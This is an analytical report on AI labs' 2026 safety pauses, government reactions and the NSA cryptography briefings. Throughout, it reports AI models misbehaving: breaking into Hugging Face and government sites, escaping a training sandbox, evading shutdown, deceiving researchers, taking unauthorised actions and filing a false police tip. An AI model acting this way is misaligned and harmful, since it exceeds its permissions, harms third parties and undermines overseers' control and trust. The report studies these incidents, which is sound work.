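# How an AI lab could present and coordinate a pause so that its government does not turn to rivals

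## What backlash could a pausing AI lab face from its government?

A few companies, known as AI labs and most of them American, train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026, two of these labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused part of this work on safety grounds. Such a pause is deliberate and temporary, and it usually covers only part of a lab's work.

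The US government both regulates AI labs and buys from them, and many officials regard the American lead over China in AI as a national asset. A lab that pauses could therefore face a competitiveness backlash, in which officials who decide that the pause weakens the country withdraw contracts or political backing from the lab, or transfer them to its rivals.

### What a lab can halt, and why it might halt alone

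A lab builds a model in stages and can stop at any of them. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its current models remain on sale during the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

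OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and came after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's lasted several weeks and came after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning set-ups as a source of the trouble. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, makes up a large part of the training that follows pretraining.

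A lab can also restrict internal use. Staff work with a new model before any customer does, and they increasingly use it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this as a main reason for slowing down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dates a drastic acceleration in AI to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing part in its own development. A lab that keeps a new model from its researchers gives up some of that speed, but outsiders have few ways to check that the researchers aren't using it.

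Last comes release. A lab that withholds a finished model loses revenue straight away but still has the model.

An accident sometimes forces a lab to act alone, as in the summer, but Anthropic's later delay had no such trigger. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a longer-term motive, a "Race to the Top" in which one lab's careful practice attracts recruits and customers until competitors copy it.

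Labs also face considerable pressure not to slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic also has public shareholders to answer to, because it listed on the stock market eleven days before announcing its delay.

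### The official's reasoning

The argument that leads from a pause to a backlash has four steps.

1. The country's lead over China is short.
2. The lab has stopped some of the work that keeps the country ahead.
3. A rival has not stopped.
4. Government support should therefore go to the rival.

Many people, including some who want a slowdown, think a pause could let rival countries take the lead in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a fear among labs and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

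Officials fear Chinese rivals, but the rival they support would have to be American, since no US agency will give a contract to a Chinese lab. The argument therefore only works if a domestic competitor is still training and is good enough to replace the paused lab. This is probably true at the moment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the November essay in which Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An agency that switched suppliers would lose little in quality, so its threat to switch is believable.

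Officials may also worry about the economy. Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations piece, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, and thinks any commercially harmful decision by the big labs would probably affect the whole economy. An official could replace China with falling share prices in step 1 and reach the same conclusion.

The argument is weakest between its second and fourth steps. A halt at one lab may harm the country very little, or less than an accident would. Amodei's own answer is roughly the same. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how long the US lead is.

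### How long the lead is

There is no single figure, and the available ones measure different things.

The shortest estimate comes from comparing general benchmark scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

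The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It has since grown to 93 days because no better open model has appeared, and it will shrink when one does. The comparison also leaves out Chinese models that nobody can download, and, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lead looks about twice as long in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI combines cybersecurity tests into one index, and Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with the closed models of 6–7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same range in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months, close to Raschka's result.

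Governments have measured the gap as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's civilian body for testing AI models. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, partly on whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot has since released a stronger model, so this result is somewhat dated.

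The US has a different and larger lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. We can infer little from this about whose model is better today, but quite a lot about who can catch up after a delay.

An official's answer will depend heavily on which of these figures they compare with Anthropic's six weeks. Forty-two days is nearly half of Raschka's 93 days but about a fifth of Epoch AI's 6–7 months. Neither fraction really measures how far the pause sets the US back, because other US labs carry on in the meantime. And if Chinese labs learn partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), delaying an American model delays them too.

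The backlash could also depend on the kind of pause. Raschka's method counts only public models, so if the leading lab withholds a release, the measured lead can shrink even though the lab has lost no ability. A halt to pretraining doesn't change today's comparison and would affect it months later, if at all. Officials who watch public scores could therefore react most strongly to the kind of pause that sets the country back least.

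### What officials can do to a lab

Officials have several means of acting on their conclusion, and most of them can hurt one lab and help another at the same time.

| Means | How it could hurt the pausing lab or help a rival |
|---|---|
| Awarding or ending contracts | The lab loses income and a prestigious customer; the competitor that takes over the work gains both. |
| Supplier designations | A finding that the lab is a supply-chain risk can bar it from defence work and leave the field to competitors. |
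| Export orders | Limits on foreign sales cut the lab's income abroad; a competitor without such limits can pick up the customers. |
| Help with computing power and energy | Quick permits, public land or grid connections let a favoured competitor train sooner. |
| Antitrust enforcement | An investigation costs the lab money and time, and fear of one can stop it from agreeing a joint pause. |
| Public criticism | Customers and investors may take fright, and agencies learn which supplier is out of favour. |

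An AI lab has already faced some of this backlash. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although that dispute was over limits on military use of its models, not a pause.

A government could respond to a pause in three ways that are easily confused. Officials may criticise the pause but leave every contract in place. They may stop supporting the lab, for example by letting an agreement lapse or never issuing a promised permit. Or they may give the contract or permit to a competitor. Backlash here means lost or transferred support that results from the pause, not criticism alone. The cause can be hard to establish, because agencies also change suppliers over price, performance and politics, and officials who drop a lab for pausing don't have to say so.

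One example of criticism came from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, in September 2026. Labs had called for a slower pace, and Amodei wanted a waiver from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down but should stop asking for the law's suspension "so you can form a cartel". His reply was hostile, and it closed off, or tried to close off, one route to a joint pause. But Sacks did not object to the slowdown itself or threaten anyone's contracts.

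### Five measures, and an objection to them

A lab that wants to pause and keep its government's support could try at least five things, each addressing part of the official's reasoning.

- **Pre-briefing.** The lab tells security agencies about the risk and the planned halt before it tells the public, in the hope that officials will see a shared problem instead of a company walking off the job.
- **Government testing.** If a public body such as CAISI confirms the danger, an official no longer has to take the lab's word that stopping was necessary.
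- **Protection against theft.** Whoever copies a model's weights has the model, so a lab can present a halt spent on securing them as a way of keeping the country's lead.
- **Continued defence work.** The lab goes on serving military and intelligence customers throughout, so that they have no gap for a competitor to fill.
- **A joint pause.** If the other leading labs stop too, step 3 fails at home and officials have no American rival to turn to.

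The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, is especially important to brief in advance. It also examines unreleased AI models, so it may be able to judge a lab's warning for itself.

The last measure has had some encouragement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026, though that is still far short of stopping together.

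A lab has serious reasons to ignore all five. Whether a model is dangerous does not depend on who holds office, and a lab that lets officials' preferences decide what it halts will tend to halt the work they value least, which may not be the most dangerous. It may also lose the public's trust. Under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing", a natural gap between training runs presented as caution, and another was suspicious that it would end at about the time the new Congress arrived. An announcement visibly tailored to Washington would be received even worse than that plain one. Nolan quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and a pause that changes with each administration would be hard to predict.

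The reply is that official reactions can themselves change the danger. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under the same post, gave the example of a lab that believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the lab stays in front, and 60% if someone else leads. Stopping permanently would then lower the chance of a good outcome, but the lab would probably keep its lead through a short pause. If the pause carries a 10% chance of losing the lead, it is worthwhile if it raises the 80% by a little over two percentage points. If officials respond by moving contracts and computing power to a competitor, and the chance of losing the lead rises to 30%, the same pause has to add between eight and nine points.

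These percentages are all made up, and every lab is inclined to think itself the safest developer. But if a lab's estimates are similar, it has a safety reason to care what officials do next. The same calculation also limits how much it should concede to them, since any concession that makes the pause less useful reduces the gain that was supposed to justify it.

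## How did US officials respond when OpenAI halted training in 2026?

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier work three times between July and September 2026. In news coverage of those halts, US officials commented often on AI accidents and calls for an industry-wide slowdown, but said almost nothing about OpenAI's decisions to stop. Their near-silence is mildly encouraging for a lab that fears a backlash, though these halts gave officials little to object to.

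### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first halt. The Associated Press covered the other halts in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

| When | What stopped | OpenAI's reason | Condition for restarting | Restart |
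|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Safeguards had to catch up with more capable models | Stricter security for each piece of work; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | By August 18 for the two-week part; no date given for the largest run |
| About September 25 | Training, evaluating and running the most capable models with tools, such as a web browser | A model had got out of a restricted training environment | OpenAI validates its fixes and finishes more adversarial testing | October 1 |
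| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | None stated, beyond meeting that bar | No date given |

In the first halt, right after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On August 7 it also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Work on customer products continued throughout.

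OpenAI gave no exact start or end dates for the two-week halt, but it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is lasting, because the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. An official worried about the speed of American AI development might reasonably care more about that overhead than about the halt itself.

The second halt was wider but even shorter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to an incident on September 20. It reports that the model involved will not resume training and that OpenAI planned a fresh run with improvements to alignment. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, six days after announcing the halt, and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes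 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI published its detailed account of the new arrangements, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, so anyone in Washington who first learned of the restart from that post did so three weeks after it happened.

OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions, and its record on this is mixed. In August it announced that staff would pause any suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI published this procedure, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. On October 22, after training had resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities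 in OpenAI's internal system. An official could fairly doubt the company's judgement about when it is safe to restart, and might then doubt its judgement about when it has to stop.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of case because OpenAI halted a release. Accounts differ on whether it cancelled the model or only delayed it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) followed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its launch plans, whereas Beaumont described a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar reported that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. Holding it back was a significant sacrifice for OpenAI, since people expected the model to be much better at working without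 human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so its customers already had new models.

### Who heard first, and what OpenAI argued

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI told any agency about a halt before it told the public. In August, journalists were the first outsiders known to have heard. The company told Axios early in the month that it was pausing some work, and briefed reporters on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither Axios nor Forlini mentions a briefing for officials, though one may have taken place, since such briefings are meant to be private.

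In September OpenAI contacted the federal agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways over the summer. It warned them about that use, not about a planned halt or the reasons for it. Condon doesn't say whether the warnings came before or after the public disclosure. OpenAI wasn't always quick to give such warnings. Its agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, but the authorities there didn't hear about it until September.

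OpenAI justified the halt by the danger of its own models. In its August post, the company began with the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. It then argued that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve, so monitoring, alignment and security have to stay ahead. The post contains nothing about China, the American lead or any government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came a little closer to an official's concerns when he talked to reporters. Forlini quotes him on the need for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". In September the company again focused on safety, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

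OpenAI later published a more political statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It is dated November 30, two months after the September halt, so it did not announce any of the three stops. It opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control. It also says that AI is already strengthening national security and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. These points might reassure a nervous official, but OpenAI uses them mainly to explain why it should keep building and doesn't connect them to its earlier halts.

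OpenAI therefore tried very little of what a lab might do to prevent a backlash. It kept selling its products and called for coordination, but it did not present its halts as protecting the country's lead or cite a government test as grounds for them. If it escaped a backlash, that was probably not because it presented the halts carefully to Washington.

### What officials said and did

US officials first responded to the breach at Hugging Face, and their responses pushed towards more caution. On July 29, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, President Trump said the administration was weighing AI controls, but warned that the US had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). The breach also led to a Senate investigation. Neither response penalised OpenAI for halting training. If anything, a company facing Senate investigators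 has an extra reason to stop, because if it carried on it would have to explain why.

Officials responded differently on September 13, after several industry leaders had called for a slowdown. In *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, Duster (2026) reported that Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and thought the US would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into regulation.

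Two of the most powerful people in the government made this argument, which is close to the reasoning behind a competitiveness backlash. But both were opposing a general slowdown, and Johnson wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer instead. A company that stops its own training for safety reasons is arguably doing what he asked. David Sacks's reply to the labs that month also left them free to slow down on their own.

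It is unclear whether Trump's best-known remark on the subject was aimed at OpenAI. In late September he told reporters outside the White House that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", and added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Condon included the remark in a story about OpenAI's halt, but presented it as a follow-up to Trump's meeting that week with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The two had agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Trump was now suggesting that he planned no crackdown of his own.

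Condon does not say who "they" are. Trump could have meant the Chinese government, or the American critics he had called "negative forces" two weeks earlier. Nothing in the report shows that he was responding to OpenAI or that anyone had asked him about its halt, so the remark should not be counted as backlash against a pausing lab. It could still affect such a lab indirectly, because an official deciding whom to support will have heard the president describe brakes as something rivals want America to apply.

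The agencies involved in the incidents were more restrained. The evaluator Transluce had reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". OpenAI's agents had also taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere. A spokesperson for the commission said only that the agents had accessed nothing confidential. These incidents gave both agencies a much better excuse to turn against OpenAI than the halt did, but both played them down.

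The White House had not shut OpenAI out either. On September 28, the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Beaumont reported that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day and that Brockman, OpenAI's president, was expected to attend. This is weak evidence of goodwill, since the White House may have planned the meeting well before the halt. But it could have withdrawn the invitation if it had wanted to punish OpenAI for stopping.

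### Whether any work moved to a rival

None of these reports describes a contract, permit or other support passing from OpenAI to a competitor because of a halt. This is only weak evidence that no support moved, because reporters wrote most of them within days of an accident or announcement, long before an agency could have replaced a supplier, and were not writing about procurement. Federal contract records for the following months would be a better test.

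Even if those records contain nothing, it would be unwise to conclude that a lab can pause safely. Two weeks is about 15% of the 93-day American lead that Sebastian Raschka calculated in December, and six days is about 6%. A procurement officer would barely have had time to draft a request for bids before OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI also kept selling its products, so agencies that used them did not need to replace them. The largest reinforcement learning run is a partial exception, because OpenAI still had it on hold on August 18 and had given no restart date. But it would have been hard for an official to notice that this run had stopped, because the public had never seen it and the model was not yet on sale.

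Each stop also followed bad news about OpenAI's own models, so it is hard to know how officials would have responded to a lab that stopped when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

### Halts after an incident and halts by choice

A lab hardly needs to argue for stopping after a serious incident. An official who objected to the September halt would have had to explain why OpenAI should keep training models it had just failed to contain, in the same week it admitted its agents had misused information from government websites. The facts were public, and for at least a few days, continuing looked riskier than stopping.

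When a lab chooses to halt before any accident, its evidence is mostly internal, there are no victims, and it could plainly have carried on. Any loss to the country then looks like the result of one company's preference. I expect officials to have considerably more reason to object on competitiveness grounds to a chosen halt than to one forced by an accident.

However, an accident gives officials another reason to turn to rivals, because the lab may be an unreliable supplier. If an agency dropped OpenAI because the company's agents misbehaved, OpenAI would lose the same money as if the agency had left over the halt. A lab that waits for an accident to justify its pause therefore accepts a different political risk, in addition to the harm from the accident.

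A lab that chooses its own date, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, can also prepare its customers and say when it expects to restart. OpenAI had about five days between the September incident and its announcement.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision was the closest OpenAI came to halting by choice, because the company found the problems in its own tests and had not released the model. This halt was also the most likely to show up in public comparisons of models, yet neither Beaumont nor Gangwar reports a complaint from any official. Both wrote within about a day of the news, so officials had had little time to complain.

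The August halt suggests a possible compromise, in which a lab commits in advance to stop when its tests show a particular level of danger. Officials would find it harder to dismiss such a halt as a whim or a political gesture because the rule would predate it, and the lab would not have to wait for an accident. But OpenAI weakened this advantage on the day it explained the halt. It also said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which Axios dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The company described this as a tightening of its standards, and it may well be, but officials have little reason to treat a rule as binding if the lab starts to rewrite it the first time it applies.

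## Does it help to brief security agencies before announcing a pause?

When a lab pauses voluntarily, most of its evidence for doing so is internal, and some may be too dangerous to publish. Briefing security agencies before the announcement is one way to share that evidence privately.

The cryptography findings of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether briefing security agencies helps. Labs privately warned the NSA that their models might soon be able to break widely used encryption. Officials asked them to pause the work and later publicly praised their cooperation. That was a good result for the labs, but officials wanted this pause, so we can infer much less about how they would treat a lab that briefed them on a pause they did not want.

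### How an early briefing could prevent a backlash

An official who first hears of a pause from a reporter may have an hour or two to respond, and will probably raise an objection that needs no technical knowledge, such as that the pause helps China. With a few weeks' notice, the official can find out which agencies depend on the affected model, warn the White House and allied governments, and ask specialists to check the lab's evidence.

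Officials who took part in the planning can also claim some of the credit by telling the public that the government spotted a danger and dealt with it. It would be awkward for them to attack the lab later over a plan they helped make.

Privacy matters most when the evidence is dangerous. Suppose a model has found a way to break a common form of encryption. Publishing the method would let anyone use it, but if the lab publishes nothing, sceptics can dismiss the pause as marketing. The lab can instead use a classified channel, a protected way of passing secrets to officials with security clearances, to show the method to experts who can check it and then vouch for it to their colleagues.

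However, early notice is just as useful to an official who dislikes the pause. They could use the time to line up another supplier, or press the lab to drop the plan while it is still secret. Briefing an agency early therefore looks most promising when the agency is likely to agree that the danger is real.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and much else by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. A model that finds a quicker solution weakens everything that depends on that problem. Governments expected quantum computers to solve some of these problems eventually, so they already had a replacement to recommend. NIST had set standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

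In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, as VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

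Accounts differ on whether all three labs paused at the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that they had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei wrote on the same day that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Outsiders have no obvious way to check, because the labs do this work internally, on unreleased models.

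The news came out piecemeal, and Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, traced the order in which different outlets reported it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From summer | Labs report their progress privately to the NSA and CAISI |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill |
| November 30 | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused such work |
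| December 2 | The NSA issues a public notice, and three agencies issue a separate statement |
| December 3 | The *Financial Times* links the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic; the *New York Times* reports the NSA's request that both pause |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a joint statement, which the White House shares |
| December 6 | Axios and Reuters describe the private talks, and Reuters adds Google's pause |

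The government published two documents on December 2 for different readers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA addressed its notice to the people who run and supply the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, and urged them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites and sign software.

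The other document was a joint statement from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

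Officials had clearly used their time to prepare. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call in a joint statement the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight companies could hardly have agreed on a text without advance warning. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quoted the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery "is new" and "is valid".

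Whitehouse's remark is probably the best argument for a private channel. The labs have published neither their methods nor the names of the affected systems, so independent cryptographers cannot check the claim. Yet officials in two countries publicly supported it. A lab that announced it had found something alarming and secret, without first briefing officials, would have had much more difficulty convincing people.

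OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their part in a statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had "promptly reported" them to the government and had since consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both are now bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

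The White House shared this statement on X together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei quotes Clayton as calling cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Such wording would be very helpful to a lab that fears a backlash over competitiveness.

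The briefings did much less to prevent public surprise. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts pointed out there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The confusion arose partly because Anthropic had published separate papers a few days earlier on possible attacks against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption methods. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant those papers.

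NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But the labs didn't explain until two days later that the papers and the secret findings were unrelated. A lab that pauses for reasons it can't publish should expect people to guess at its reasons in the same way, and should prepare a public explanation as well as a private one.

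### How far the case applies to other pauses

The case shows that officials' dislike of slowing down has limits. Within weeks of President Trump's remark about not "putting on brakes", Anthropic had put its cryptography research on hold at the request of the NSA, an agency in his own administration. The NSA wanted less AI research in that area once it saw a specific threat to something it protects.

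This episode does not show that a briefing can win over an official who opposes a pause. The labs brought the NSA findings and, as far as these accounts show, had no plan to halt anything. Officials then proposed the halt themselves, so they had no reason to punish the labs for it. A fair test would require a lab to tell the NSA that it was about to stop something the agency wanted to continue, and nobody has reported such a case.

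The halt was also narrow. It covered one line of research with few customers, and none of the accounts suggests that the labs stopped training or selling general models because of it. No agency had to do without a product. Officials would lose something from the start if a lab halted pretraining or withdrew a model that the military already uses.

A warning about encryption is unusually likely to get an intelligence agency's attention. The government's own secrets depend on encryption, and the NSA employs some of the best code-breakers in the world, so its staff could understand the danger and judge the evidence. Geo News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI made roughly this point on a podcast, calling encryption a "little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. An agency might be less concerned by evidence that a model deceives its own researchers, because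 such deception threatens no particular government system and is harder to demonstrate.

Competition with China also gave officials a reason to want this work stopped, though fear of China is an argument against most pauses. VandeHei reports that some in the intelligence agencies feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

Finally, the White House did not publicly endorse the pause. The joint statement it shared does not mention a halt to research. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened the safeguards that prevent those models from helping to develop new attacks. They also defended this kind of research as good practice. The labs were praised for reporting a danger early and cooperating afterwards, and there is little basis for reading this as praise for the pause.

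### Goldwasser's objection

Some cryptographers think the government was wrong to ask for the pause at all. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that research should continue. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so stress-testing makes it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI also cited Goldwasser in their joint statement to support the point that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

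Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had taken nearly two months at Anthropic, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

On those figures, Anthropic has used up about two thirds of the lead, though only in this one field, and nobody has published a measurement of the gap in cryptography. Industry figures in Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) also argued that controls on research would harm national security. These critics are using against officials the same argument that officials might use against a pausing lab.

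The strength of the objection depends on how long the pause lasts. The real protection comes from moving to new encryption, which is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. An executive order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If foreign labs are only months behind, they could find the same weaknesses long before then, whatever American labs do. The NSA has also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026), and a pause of a few months does little to protect that data.

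A short pause is easier to justify than an open-ended one. Stealing a finished method gives a rival immediate access to it, whereas rediscovering it takes time, skill and computing power. It is therefore reasonable to pause for a few weeks while the labs secure their results and the government drafts its warning. An open-ended pause mostly prevents American defenders from finding other weaknesses.

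Goldwasser's objection also applies better to research than to some other kinds of frontier work. Anyone with enough ability can find a mathematical weakness, so one lab's restraint does not keep it hidden for long. But a lab that stops because it cannot control its own model removes the danger from that model, even if every other lab carries on. A lab that briefs officials on such a halt should explain this difference, because otherwise they are likely to hear the familiar complaint that it hands the work to China.

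### When officials hear late

Officials have reacted badly to learning about AI incidents months later. For example, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but still called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

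In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The cryptography findings were potentially far more serious than either incident, yet the labs that reported them received compliments. We can't put the whole difference down to timing, because in Australia and Philadelphia the labs' own agents had misbehaved towards the people complaining, whereas the flaws in cryptography had always existed and were nobody's fault. The prime minister was also condemning the incident as a whole, so it's unclear how much of the anger was about the delay. The police complaint is better evidence because it was specifically about lateness.

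Neither lab was announcing a pause in these cases, but a lab that halts after an accident will often have to report the accident too. If officials learn from the same news story that an agent broke into their systems, that the lab has known for weeks and that it has now stopped training, they will have little patience for its reasons. The lab should tell the affected agency before it explains the halt to anyone else. But it can only report what it has noticed, and part of the delay in Philadelphia came from Anthropic's failure to detect the false tip. Better monitoring may therefore help a lab's relations with officials as much as a better list of contacts.

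### What officials may ask for in return

A lab that briefs an agency early gives it a chance to influence the plan. The agency may first ask the lab to keep quiet. Zvi (2026) recalls in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the private talks on cryptography stayed secret for months, although rumours spread before the official notice. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had emphasised to the government "the need to move responsibly and quickly", which suggests that they wanted to warn people sooner. When the NSA did go public, it moved faster than the companies had expected, and VandeHei reports that all three were pleased.

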